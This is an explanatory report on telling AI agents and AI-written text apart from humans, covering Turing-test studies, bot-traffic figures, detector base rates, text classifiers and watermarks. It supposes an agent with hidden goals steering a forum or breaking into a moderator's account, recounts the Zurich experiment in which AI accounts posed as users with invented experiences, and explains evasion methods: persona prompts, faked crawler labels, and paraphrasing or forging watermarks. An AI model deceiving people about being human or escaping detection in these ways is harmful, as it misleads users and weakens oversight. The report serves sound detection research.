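# Detecting AI agents with goals of their own: how hard it is to tell advanced AI from humans

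## What would it mean to detect such an agent, and why is it hard?

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. Developers train it on very large collections of mostly human writing, then train it further to follow instructions. By itself, it only produces text. An AI agent is a system, usually a language model with tools, that works towards a goal by taking a series of actions, such as opening web pages, filling in forms, sending messages or running code. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and gives it its task.

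Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, describe how such a system browses the web. It combines a model that reasons and plans, a set of tools for acting on a page, and a system prompt, which is a block of standing instructions. At each step, the software gives the model the current page as underlying code, an annotated screenshot, or both. The model outputs a command, such as clicking a button or typing a line of text, and the software carries it out in the browser. The cycle then repeats with the updated page. Wang and colleagues ran seven of these agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, on a mock website where they had to book a flight, shop and reply in a forum. All seven finished every task, typically within three minutes. An operator can approve every click or leave the agent to run unattended.

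### Three questions about one account

Detecting an AI agent with goals of its own means finding out whether the source is a machine, whether it is acting without a person directing it, and whether its goals are its own. An agent's own goal is one that guides its actions and that its operator did not give it. Answering one of these three questions does not settle the others, though they are easy to confuse.

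Suppose an account on a town's residents' forum has posted most evenings since March against a plan to close a car park, and the moderator learns for certain that a language model produces the text of the posts. The account may still belong to a retired shopkeeper who decides what to say and has a chatbot tidy up her drafts. Or it may belong to a campaign consultant who picks the threads and approves each reply, or to a consultant who typed a single instruction in March and has not checked the account since.

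Now suppose the moderator learns that nobody has touched the account for a month. The goal may still be the consultant's, since an agent can follow its operator's instructions unattended. The account may not use a language model at all, since a thirty-line script can also repost the same notice every evening by itself.

An AI agent can have goals of its own even when a human operator is involved. The consultant might approve every draft without noticing that the drafts steer the discussion towards something she never asked for. What the account says about itself is weak evidence, because an operator can instruct a model to write that it has escaped its makers and wants to be free. Even if the moderator finds a person typing every word, that person may be paid per post to follow somebody else's script.

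An unsanctioned agent acts outside what its operator authorised, whatever its motive, so it may not have goals of its own. If the consultant's agent broke into the moderator's account to win the argument about the car park, it would be unsanctioned, but its goal would still be the one she gave it.

Most detection methods, from Alan Turing's conversational test of 1950 onwards, test only whether the source is a machine. Working out what would count as evidence of a machine's goals is a separate and harder problem. Businesses already face a version of it. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) describes an agent that browses products rapidly and completes a checkout. The agent could be shopping for a customer or committing fraud, and its behaviour is the same in both cases.

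Cloudflare, a company whose network stands between many websites and their visitors, goes further and calls the contrast between humans and bots misleading. Its *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) states that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans", and that a site owner mostly wants to know whether a visit is an attack or whether a crawler is worth the load it puts on the site. That seems right for a shop but fits the residents' forum less well, because readers there give weight to a post partly because they assume a neighbour wrote it, and ten accounts run by one operator pass for ten neighbours.

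### Why the machine is harder to spot

A language model learns its phrasing from letters, arguments, jokes and forum posts that people wrote. Its default style may still be recognisable, but an operator can change it with a persona prompt, which tells the model to write as a particular kind of person, such as a 58-year-old butcher who types without capitals and gets angry about parking.

The technical traces that accompany the text have also become similar for agents and people. Wang and colleagues point out that many browsing agents run on Chromium, the open-source software underneath Google Chrome, so they send websites the same generic user-agent string (the line of text that identifies a browser) as millions of people do. Some agents run on the user's own computer, so their traffic comes from an ordinary home connection. They may also use the person's accounts, which come with a real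 name, history and payment card. HUMAN Security found that about 9% of the agent traffic it observed in 2025 went to account pages and 5% to login steps, which the company takes as a sign that agents were working inside their users' logged-in sessions.

Some agents identify themselves. OpenAI and Google, among others, cryptographically sign requests from their platforms so that a website can check where a request came from. But signing is voluntary, and an operator who expects to be blocked has good reason not to do it. Unsigned labels can also be faked. HUMAN Security found that a significant portion of the requests labeled as coming from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots did not originate on those companies' infrastructure. Attackers had used the names because many sites allow requests from known crawlers.

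Meanwhile, people's web traffic has come to look more like that of machines. Cloudflare lists a chief executive whose browser summarises the news, an enthusiast who automates a ticket purchase as soon as sales open, a visually impaired person who uses a screen reader, and employees whose company routes all their traffic through a proxy (an intermediary server). In each case the website receives a request that doesn't show who, if anyone, is at the other end.

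### How much of the web is automated

On 3 June 2026 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, announced that bots (programs that make requests automatically) had overtaken people online. Bots made 57.5% of requests for HTML, the files that hold the text and structure of web pages, and people made 42.5%, according to Shrivastava in *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance*. People still make well over half of all requests. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's public data, puts the bots' share at 35.5% for July to September 2026. A likely reason for the difference is that a person's browser fetches dozens of images and scripts along with each page, while a crawler can fetch the HTML alone.

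It is also doubtful that the crossover was new. According to TechRadar's *Cloudflare report reveals global internet internet traffic grew 19% in 2025*, non-AI bots already made about half of all HTML requests that year, seven percentage points more than people did. According to heise online's *Bots uebernehmen Internet frueher als gedacht*, Prince could not date the change exactly and called the data somewhat fuzzy. Osmonbekov's *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (2026) reports that Thales, a French security group, put the automated share at 53% in its 2026 report and dated the crossover to 2023. No provider sees the whole web, and each decides for itself what counts as automated. On 24 September 2026, the bot share in Cloudflare's data rose overnight by about two percentage points in the United States, Germany and Singapore alike. TechnologyChecker suspects a change in how traffic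 was classified, because traffic patterns in unrelated countries rarely change on the same day.

Little of this traffic comes from agents. A crawler works through websites in bulk and copies pages for a search index or for training models. A scraper retrieves particular facts, such as a price, often because somebody has just asked a chatbot about it. Agents navigate, fill in forms and buy things. HUMAN Security counts the three separately. In December 2025, training crawlers made up 74% of AI-driven traffic, scrapers 24% and agents 1.7%. AI-driven traffic is only part of all automated traffic. The company's widely quoted figure for the growth of agent traffic, 7,851% in a year, starts from a very low base. HUMAN Security sells protection against bots, and its data cover only its own customers.

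Cloudflare's data show a similar pattern. By TechnologyChecker's reading, training accounted for 47.6% of AI crawling in the third quarter of 2026, while 3.7% was "user action", meaning visits triggered by a user's request. Even specialists blur the difference between agents and other automated traffic. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that "agent traffic crossed a historic threshold", but the figure they then give is for all non-human traffic.

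These counts also come from detection systems, which, as Osmonbekov notes, can register only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known signature. They count an agent that passes for a person as human, so the 1.7% is probably closer to a lower bound than to an estimate.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector is any procedure, human or automatic, that labels a source as human or AI. Its detection rate is the share of agents it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of humans it labels as AI. When a detector labels a source as AI, the chance that the label is correct also depends on the base rate, which is the share of agents among everything tested.

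Take a forum with 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are agents. The moderators buy a detector that catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of people. It flags 95 of the 100 agents. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 people, which is 198. Of its 293 alarms, then, 95 are right, or 32%. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*, the general rule is:

share of alarms that are right = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

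If *d* stays at 95% and *f* at 2%, the value of an alarm changes with the base rate alone:

| Agents among 10,000 accounts | Agents flagged | People flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | about 200 | about 5% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |

None of this shows in a single accuracy figure. The detector in the worked case labels 98% of accounts correctly, but a detector that called every account human would label 99% correctly.

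Published tests need to be read with the same care, because researchers seldom have the mixture of agents and people that a real site has. Wang and colleagues collected 1,000 sessions from each of their seven agents and 546 from human volunteers, so about 93% of the sessions came from agents. On that mixture, more than 99% of the alarms from the forum's imperfect detector would be correct. The team held back a fifth of the data for testing, which included only roughly 109 human sessions, so a single mistaken flag would raise the false positive rate by almost a percentage point. For nine in ten alarms on the forum to be correct, that rate would have to be about 0.1%, and 109 human sessions are too few to establish a rate that low.

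False positive rates on live websites may be well above 2%. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study that found soft blocks (typically an extra check instead of a refusal) at rates of 7% to 15% because detection systems misfired on real traffic. These figures come from a news report's summary of the study, and a soft block is milder than a ban. If the forum's false positive rate were in that range, between 693 and 1,485 people would trigger an alarm, and only 6% to 12% of alarms would be correct.

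One remedy is to test the flagged accounts again with a different method. If the second detector had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 90 agents and 4 people would remain flagged. But independence is hard to achieve, because whatever made a person's traffic look automated the first time, such as an unusual browser, may well do so again.

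The base rate of agents with goals of their own is unknown, but it can only be lower than the rate for agents in general. If there were one among the 10,000 accounts, a detector for such agents with the same 95% detection rate and 2% false-positive rate would raise about 200 false alarms and at most one true one.

### What each error costs

For the 198 people, a false alarm may mean having to solve a puzzle or losing an account. The burden falls unevenly. Cloudflare observes that sites increasingly block shared proxies and that some people don't know they are using one, so the usual advice to switch it off doesn't help them. A rule that admits only devices with a manufacturer's certificate would shut out the owners of older machines. A correct alarm can also lock a person out, when the agent is an assistant booking tickets for that person.

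Blocking every flagged account on the forum would stop 95 agents but also lock out 198 people, about two for each agent. So blocking is worthwhile only if letting in an agent does more than about twice as much harm as locking out a person. A bank might accept that ratio for large transfers. A support forum for the recently bereaved probably would not, and might have a moderator review all 293 flagged accounts instead.

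Five agents get through in the worked case, and the harm they do depends on what the site lets an account do. On the residents' forum, five accounts that agree with one another could sway a thread of twenty. On other sites, agents could do more. HUMAN Security examined traffic from exposed installations of OpenClaw, an agent that works across a user's applications, and found some of them faking visits from social media at scale and others probing web applications for hidden directories. Because software is easy to copy, an operator who notices which five agents got through can also run the next hundred on the same pattern, and the detector's 95% detection rate would no longer apply.

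## Can people tell an AI from a human by talking to it?

The simplest way to detect an AI is to have a person ask questions and judge the answers. In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game based on this to replace the question of whether machines can think. In the first version, an interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman who are out of sight, and has to say which is which. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

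In this three-party form, the interrogator questions two hidden contestants and knows that exactly one is a machine. In 1952 Turing described a two-party form, in which a jury questions a single contestant who may be a person or a computer. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) points out that he gave no pass mark for the two-party form.

A success rate near 50% means different things in the two forms of the test. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* reports a two-party test of OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) in which judges took the model for a person in 54% of five-minute conversations. Temtsin and colleagues note that the same judges recognised real people as human 67% of the time. A judge who met equal numbers of each would therefore have been right in about 56% of cases, slightly better than chance. In the three-party form,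 if the machine wins half its games, the interrogator did no better than guessing.

A reader of the residents' forum is in the same position as a judge in the two-party game. She sees one account at a time, isn't guaranteed a human to compare it with, and doesn't know how many of the accounts are machines. The three-party game is probably harder for the machine, so a model that does well in it should be even harder to spot on a forum. Jannai and colleagues ran a two-party game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model playing a character. According to *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), the players were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when their partner was a bot.

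### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

Interrogators in the three-party game identified older language models as the machine more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen (2026) reported the first clear exception in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Their main results had appeared a year earlier in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*.

The researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had a split screen like a messaging app, with a person on one side and an AI system on the other, and sent the first message to each. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose which witness was human, rated their own confidence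 and gave a reason. The software delayed the AI's replies according to the length of the messages, so that fast replies would not give it away. The analysis covered 1,023 games, which had a median length of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (2025) and GPT-4o (2024), Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B (2024), and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules. They included ELIZA to check that interrogators could recognise an obviously weak imitation. They ran GPT-4.5 and LLaMA with and without a persona prompt. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the AI system as the human.

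| System | Persona prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | no | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | none | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators in both groups judged GPT-4.5 with its persona to be the human significantly more often than chance. Its 73% score means that they could tell it apart from the real person but usually mixed up which was which, so reversing their verdicts would have identified the machine in nearly three out of four games. LLaMA's 56% is closer to the 50% expected from guessing, and the undergraduates chose it as the human slightly less often than they chose the real person.

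Interrogators picked ELIZA, a sixty-year-old program, over a real person as the human in almost a quarter of its games, so some part of every figure in the table probably comes from haste or inattention. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 did significantly better than ELIZA in either group when it had only the basic instructions and no persona.

### What the persona prompt changed

Even the basic instructions told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator it was human. They also included the rules given to human players, details of the interface and news from after the model's training. The persona prompt added instructions to act as a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. This raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%.

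Jones and Bergen had picked this character after trying five prompts on seven models, so 73% is the score of the best combination they found. An operator who wrote the first persona that came to mind might do worse. But in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026), Jones says that prompting the models to pass is relatively easy.

The character seems to have worked by lowering expectations. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that displays of knowledge had little to do with it. A bored teenager who answers in five words has few chances to reveal unusually broad knowledge. Temtsin and colleagues regard this as an old trick. In 2014 the organisers of a contest at the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed Turing's test. Its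 developers had presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have led the jury to forgive its poor conversation.

That complaint is strong if the aim is to learn whether machines think, but it matters much less for detection, because an operator can choose a character whose mistakes people will forgive.

The runs without a persona are relevant to agents with goals of their own because the model had the goal of passing for a person but had to work out how to do it, as an agent would if it wanted to hide without its operator's help. Bergen interprets the results to mean that the models could appear human but were less able to work out what that would take. This is modest reassurance at best, because the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and an agent's operator may already have given it a persona for some ordinary purpose, such as answering customers.

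### Which questions helped

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day, job or other personal details. In half of games, they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19%, they asked whether the witness was human. Only 12% of games included a test of knowledge or reasoning.

Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the training data contain a lot of writing about things like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words or random keys, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions (for example, by telling it to ignore everything it was told before). Few people tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway, so their success may be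 only partly due to what they typed.

When explaining their verdicts, people most often cited the witness's style, such as a typo or a turn of phrase (27% of reasons), and the flow of the conversation (23%). Their verdicts were most accurate when they cited how directly the witness dealt with questions, or something the witness didn't know. A language model has to feign ignorance of things many people don't know, such as a minor treaty.

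The undergraduates asked more logic and mathematics questions, while the Prolific workers asked more about emotions and taboo subjects. That difference does not explain the students' better results, because they did better with all but one of the strategies. Shared knowledge may have helped, since two students at Jones and Bergen's university could ask each other about local details. The models had some information about current psychology courses at San Diego, but a student knows much more than that about the campus.

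### A stricter test with the opposite result

Temtsin and colleagues argued that no earlier experiment had properly followed Turing's instructions, so they ran both parts of the game he described in 1950. In 37 games a man tried to pass for a woman, and in another 37 OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, a model from late 2023, tried to pass for a person. The interrogator first practised on a dummy chatbot, then sat alone in a room with two laptops, one for each contestant. There was no time limit. The game ended when the interrogator put a sticky note reading "computer" or "human" on each laptop and left the room.

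Thirty-six of 37 interrogators (97%) correctly identified the computer, but only 16 of 37 (43%) correctly identified the man. Temtsin and colleagues interpret Turing's test as one a computer passes if interrogators identify it no more often than they identify the man. By that standard, GPT-4-Turbo failed by a wide margin.

In the New Zealand study, the computer games lasted about 14 minutes on average and the man-woman games 24, and only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes. Duration had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right, which is some evidence against the idea that San Diego's interrogators simply needed longer. That evidence is weak by itself, because interrogators made only one error in the computer games, so there was almost no variation in accuracy for duration to explain. Interrogators may also have stopped early when the answer was obvious.

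Jones and Bergen tested this more directly by recruiting another 205 people from Prolific for 396 games. They made every game run for the full 15 minutes, which raised the median to 22 messages per conversation. They used GPT-5 (August 2025) because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Dolan reports that interrogators chose GPT-5 with a persona as the human in 59% of its games, LLaMA-3.1 in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. In the five-minute games on Prolific, the figures were 65% for LLaMA and 27% for ELIZA. The extra time may have helped interrogators somewhat, although the two sets of games had different players. Interrogators still chose GPT-5 and LLaMA as the human more than half the time.

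The judges' skill doesn't explain the difference any better. Turing had said that the judges should not be experts on machines, so Temtsin and colleagues excluded computer science and philosophy students and staff from the games involving a computer. Most of the players studied psychology or engineering, and their average age was 22, so they were fairly similar to San Diego's undergraduates. Those undergraduates correctly identified GPT-4o without a persona in 83% of its games. The difference between 83% and 97% is small enough that unlimited time, a quiet room and a shared campus could explain it.

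That leaves the model and its instructions as the likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo was older than the models that passed, and it was instructed to answer "in formal language for up to two sentences" but also to make frequent grammatical errors and leave out punctuation. The San Diego persona was a slangy young person whose manner suited a chat window. Nobody has tested this explanation by putting that persona through the New Zealand procedure.

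Temtsin and colleagues also proposed a shorter procedure for future tests. Because success in the man-woman game did not differ significantly from chance, they suggest a 50% pass mark and a time limit of 14 to 23 minutes. San Diego's 15-minute games fall just inside that range. By this rule GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.1 with personas would both have passed, so the New Zealand result is better treated as evidence about one model and one prompt than about language models in general.

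### Do short chats with ordinary judges prove much?

Readers made this objection as soon as the San Diego results came out. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, one commenter wanted a stricter test before anyone said that AI had passed. He had tried the public version and identified the machine in two questions. He asked how many words were in his sentence, then asked again. The machine answered eight both times, while the human correctly answered nine and sounded puzzled that anyone would check.

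Another commenter replied that Turing himself had spoken of an average interrogator and five minutes of questioning. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years such an interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification. Interrogators were right in 64% of their games against GPT-4.5 without a persona, so it met the prediction. They were right 77% of the time against ELIZA, which did not meet it. Turing's prediction wasn't the pass mark for the game, though, and meeting it doesn't settle what the game shows about intelligence.

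Testing ordinary people in short exchanges is relevant to detection because these are the people a fake neighbour or a dating-site bot has to deceive, and most of them will spend less than five minutes deliberately questioning a stranger. The experiment would, however, be a poor guide to what a trained investigator could do in an hour. Jones and Bergen found that neither how much participants said they knew about language models nor how often they used chatbots had a consistent effect on accuracy. But the participants had little practice at detection with feedback, which frequent chatbot use doesn't provide.

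Another problem with the word-counting question is that it worked for commenters on a particular model in 2025, and the weakness it exploited may already be gone. GPT-5 is the newest model in any of these experiments, so their percentages cannot be applied to models released in 2026.

### Pupils looking for their own doubles

Practice seems to help, at least when players know one another. In *Detecting AI Impostors*, Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026) studied middle-school pupils at a summer camp in Texas who played a game called DoppelBot. Three pupils, unable to see one another's screens, joined a chat with three AI players, each of which impersonated one of the pupils. The pupils voted on whom to remove after every 100 seconds of chat, and they won if they removed all the impostors.

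The impostors ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and worked in three stages. The first decided whether to reply, so that the impostor didn't answer everything. The second wrote a plain reply using the pupil's name, hobbies and other details. The third rewrote it in the pupil's style, based on messages the real pupil had already sent. Before the second day of play, the pupils filled in worksheets about their slang and favourite topics, and the researchers added these to the impostors' instructions. By the researchers' measures, the impostors' messages became more like the pupils'. One boy noticed that his impostor had copied the extra letters he put on the end of "Lebron".

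The share of the pupils' votes that went to an AI player rose from 79.3% on the first day to 86.7% on the second, despite the better imitation. The increase was not statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.10), but a second analysis, which accounted for differences between players and the stage of the game, found a significant effect of the second day.

Two features of the game make these percentages higher than they would be elsewhere. A pupil who voted at random against one of the other five players would be right 60% of the time in the first round. Each pupil also knew that the player using their name was an impostor, and a vote against that player counted as correct. The change from one day to the next is therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

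The pupils' tactics changed too. Nearly 38% of their messages were random or irrelevant on the first day, but only 9% were on the second. Messages that relied on something the AI could not know rose from 3% to 15%. One pupil asked for a full last name. Another asked what colour the wall was and how many people were in the chat. The impostor said six people, but the pupils knew there were only three. These questions work because they concern the players' surroundings and the facts they share, which an AI can't learn from general training. They would stop working if the operator gave the impostor the missing facts or a camera.

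Style was a less reliable guide. The pupils' messages averaged about 9 characters and the impostors' about 33, so length alone was a clue. But pupils also voted out classmates who used correct spelling and punctuation. One pupil admitted removing two humans in his first round, one for sending spam and the other for "talking like an AI". Judging by style can therefore produce false positives among people who write carefully.

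Schumacher and colleagues also asked three language models to classify each player from the transcripts. They scored the models by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines the share of humans a judge identifies with the share of its "human" answers that are correct. The best score was 0.684, by gpt-4o-mini. Answering "human" every time would have scored 0.651 without identifying any impostors. The study reports these scores alongside the pupils' 86.7%, but that figure is an accuracy, so it cannot be compared directly with F1.

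It also attributes the models' weakness partly to signals from the shared room that never reached the transcript. But the transcripts contained most of what a judge needed, and these small models failed to use it. Two of the researchers later read the same transcripts, with no time limit and with experience of the game, and identified about 92% of players correctly on both days.

### Voices and familiar people

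Spoken conversation adds tone, timing and breath, which a machine must also get right to pass as human. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judged spoken dialogues between two humans or between a human and a speech-generating AI system. They correctly identified about 84% of the dialogues with a machine, much better than the San Diego interrogators did in text against GPT-4.5. But they also mistook about 30% of the dialogues between humans for machine speech.

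If 100 of every 10,000 callers to a helpline were machines, the same share as in the forum example, listeners with these error rates would flag 84 machines and more than 2,900 people, so fewer than 3% of those flagged would be machines. Nine AI models did worse than the human judges, with an average accuracy of 45%. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), reached 63%, and several labelled most of the dialogues as human.

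A scammer who pretends to be a victim's daughter has to sound like her to someone who knows her, whereas the machines in that test could sound like anybody. Wellyanto and colleagues studied this kind of impersonation in text. Their lead author gave a system built on Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) his personality test results, a 2,400-word autobiography and an archive of 434,085 messages from ten years of his conversations. For each reply, the system retrieved the 50 most relevant passages from the archive and imitated them, adding delays to simulate typing.

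The author's friends and colleagues then chatted with two hidden players about a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. When the author played against the system, they identified him in 13 of 20 rounds. When one of his friends imitated him against the system, they picked the system over the friend in 7 of 10. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance. People were not much better at this without a machine. Among ten groups of acquaintances, interrogators told the real friend from another friend's imitation in 17 of 30 rounds. Those who got it wrong reported 72% confidence on average.

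The rules made the interrogators' job harder than it would be in real life. Wellyanto and colleagues set a topic partly to prevent questions such as "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", which would have ended the game at once. A worried parent can ask that question, but it protects her only if the answer isn't in the message archive, and it may well be there.

### When nobody is looking for a machine

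The judges in San Diego, in New Zealand and at the summer camp knew that at least one machine was in the game. Schumacher and colleagues point out that this makes players more suspicious than people normally are online, where they tend to assume that a writer is human. So the experiments probably overstate how often people would notice a machine unprompted, and may also overstate how often they would mistake one another for machines.

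Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment in conditions closer to ordinary ones. From late 2024 to early 2025, they used language models to write well over a thousand comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posed as ordinary users, and some claimed experiences that would give an argument weight, such as working as a trauma counsellor. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and the moderators objected strongly when they made the experiment public in April 2025.

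According to the researchers' draft report, no user had raised the concern that AI had written the comments. Some users may have suspected a bot and said nothing, and the researchers did not ask people what they thought. The experiment therefore yields no detection rate, though it does show that over several months, anyone who was suspicious did not publicly warn others. The researchers also said they had reviewed every comment before posting it, so a user who correctly guessed that a machine wrote the text would still have been wrong to think that no person was running the account.

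## Can software tell from the text alone?

A text that readers accept as human can still contain evidence that a machine wrote it. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study with more than 3,800 human interrogators, distinguishes replies that contain no usable trace of their source from replies whose traces the interrogator overlooks. Software can help in the second case because it can compare far more features of a text than a reader can.

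Text detectors use three main methods. They measure how probable the words are according to a language model, they learn from examples labelled as human or AI, or they look for a watermark that the AI's developer built into its output.

### Scoring how probable the words are

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. After "the council will vote on the", a model might give "plan" a probability of 10% and "wretched" 0.01%. When a model writes, it mostly chooses words with a high probability, while people choose low-probability words more often. To use this difference, a detector runs the finished text through a language model, records the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and averages the logarithms of those probabilities. If the average is above a set threshold, the detector labels the text as AI-written.

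DetectGPT, from 2023, also compares the text's probability under the model with that of slightly altered copies. Changing a few words usually makes machine text less probable, because the model generated wording to which it had assigned a high probability. The same kind of change lowers the probability of human text less.

These detectors need no labelled examples, but they work best with access to the model that wrote the text, as Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* A forum moderator rarely knows which model that was. Short posts are also hard to judge because one unusual word can change the average of a ten-word message. Formulaic human writing, such as a planning notice, may score as high as machine text.

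The method does badly against current models. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had each of 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS had published between 2009 and 2018, years before ChatGPT. With thresholds that allowed 1% false positives, four freely available detectors, two of them based on probability (Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars), missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites by every version.

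### Learning from labelled examples

To train a classifier, developers collect texts they know were written by humans or by AI, then adjust a neural network until it separates the two. They don't have to specify what the network should look for, and they need only samples of a model's output, not access to the model. Pangram, a commercial detector, works this way. According to Nakajima and Mizuno, a leading computer science conference used a commercial detector in 2026 to reject 178 submissions, 18.4% of those in one track, without review.

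Classifiers can miss text from new models because they learn the patterns of particular models. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own classifiers on pairs of originals and rewrites, again allowing 1% false positives. Classifiers tested on the same model version they were trained on caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites. When a new model comes out, though, a detector's maker usually has examples only from older ones. Classifiers trained on a company's earlier versions caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 new versions, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer (August 2026).

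Those two models differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors. Across all pairs of versions, the more the word frequencies differed, the worse a classifier trained on one version did on the other. Age alone did not explain the failures, and classifiers trained on newer models could also fail on older ones. Those trained on versions of GPT-5.6 (2026) caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A detector updated for the newest models may therefore miss an agent that runs on an old one.

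Covering every version at once doesn't fully solve the problem either. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 classifiers and counted an abstract as AI-written if any of them flagged it, they caught almost every rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. On the forum with 10,000 accounts, that rate would mean almost 1,200 false alarms. A single classifier trained on a mixture of all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

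### Adding a watermark

A watermark is a statistical pattern that software adds to a text as the model writes it. In a scheme Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, the previous token seeds a pseudo-random generator that divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the software makes the model more likely to pick a green token. Because the lists change with each token, a reader doesn't notice the pattern, but a detector that can regenerate the lists can count the green tokens.

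Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step and the watermark raises the share of green tokens in the model's text to 75%. A person who writes 200 tokens will use about 100 green ones, give or take 7. The watermarked model will use about 150, which a person would practically never do by chance. In a ten-token message, the model will typically use seven or eight green tokens, but a person will use eight or more about 5% of the time, so a detector can't rely on a message that short.

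In one test that Sadasivan and colleagues cite, this watermark identified 99.8% of AI texts with a false positive rate of 1%. But it works only if whoever runs the model adds it. An operator who wants to hide can choose a model without a watermark, or run an openly released model and leave out the watermarking step.

Editing also weakens the pattern, because each replaced word removes part of it. In Sadasivan and colleagues' experiments, detection fell sharply after a second model paraphrased the text several times. They also showed that someone who collects enough watermarked output can estimate the green lists and use them to write sentences that the detector attributes to the model. So a watermark is strong evidence that a machine wrote the text only if nobody has a reason to forge it. A company could instead store everything its model writes and search for matches, but that would mean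 keeping its users' private conversations.

### False alarms on older, formal prose

Recent evaluations of the best detectors have found very few false positives. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared Pangram with general-purpose language models that were given only the text and told to judge who wrote it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) and Pangram 4.1 each identified 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. One member of the team works for Pangram's maker, but university researchers without that connection have found similar false positive rates. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, on abstracts from four subjects, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested both on news articles, Reddit posts, abstracts and Wikipedia pages.

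| Study | Detector | Human texts | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 9,687 English documents | 0 |
| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon | the same documents | 1 |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram 3.3.2 | 5,000 abstracts, 2009–2018 | 1 |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero | 306 abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0 by either |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | Pangram and GPTZero | 200 texts of several kinds | 0 by either |

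A detector that flags none of 200 people could still have an actual false positive rate of about 1.5%, or almost 150 false alarms on the forum. Nakajima and Mizuno's larger sample gives a more precise estimate. They found one error in 5,000, a rate of 0.02% with a plausible upper limit of 0.11%. At those rates, the forum's 9,900 human accounts would produce between 2 and 11 false alarms, compared with 198 from the imperfect detector in the earlier example.

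Forum posts may not give the same result. The documents in Desai and colleagues' collection average 751 words, and many are essays, peer reviews or articles. Researchers also favour text from before ChatGPT because they can be sure that people wrote it. People who read chatbot prose every day may have started to write more like it, and a test on old text can't show whether detectors flag their writing as AI-generated.

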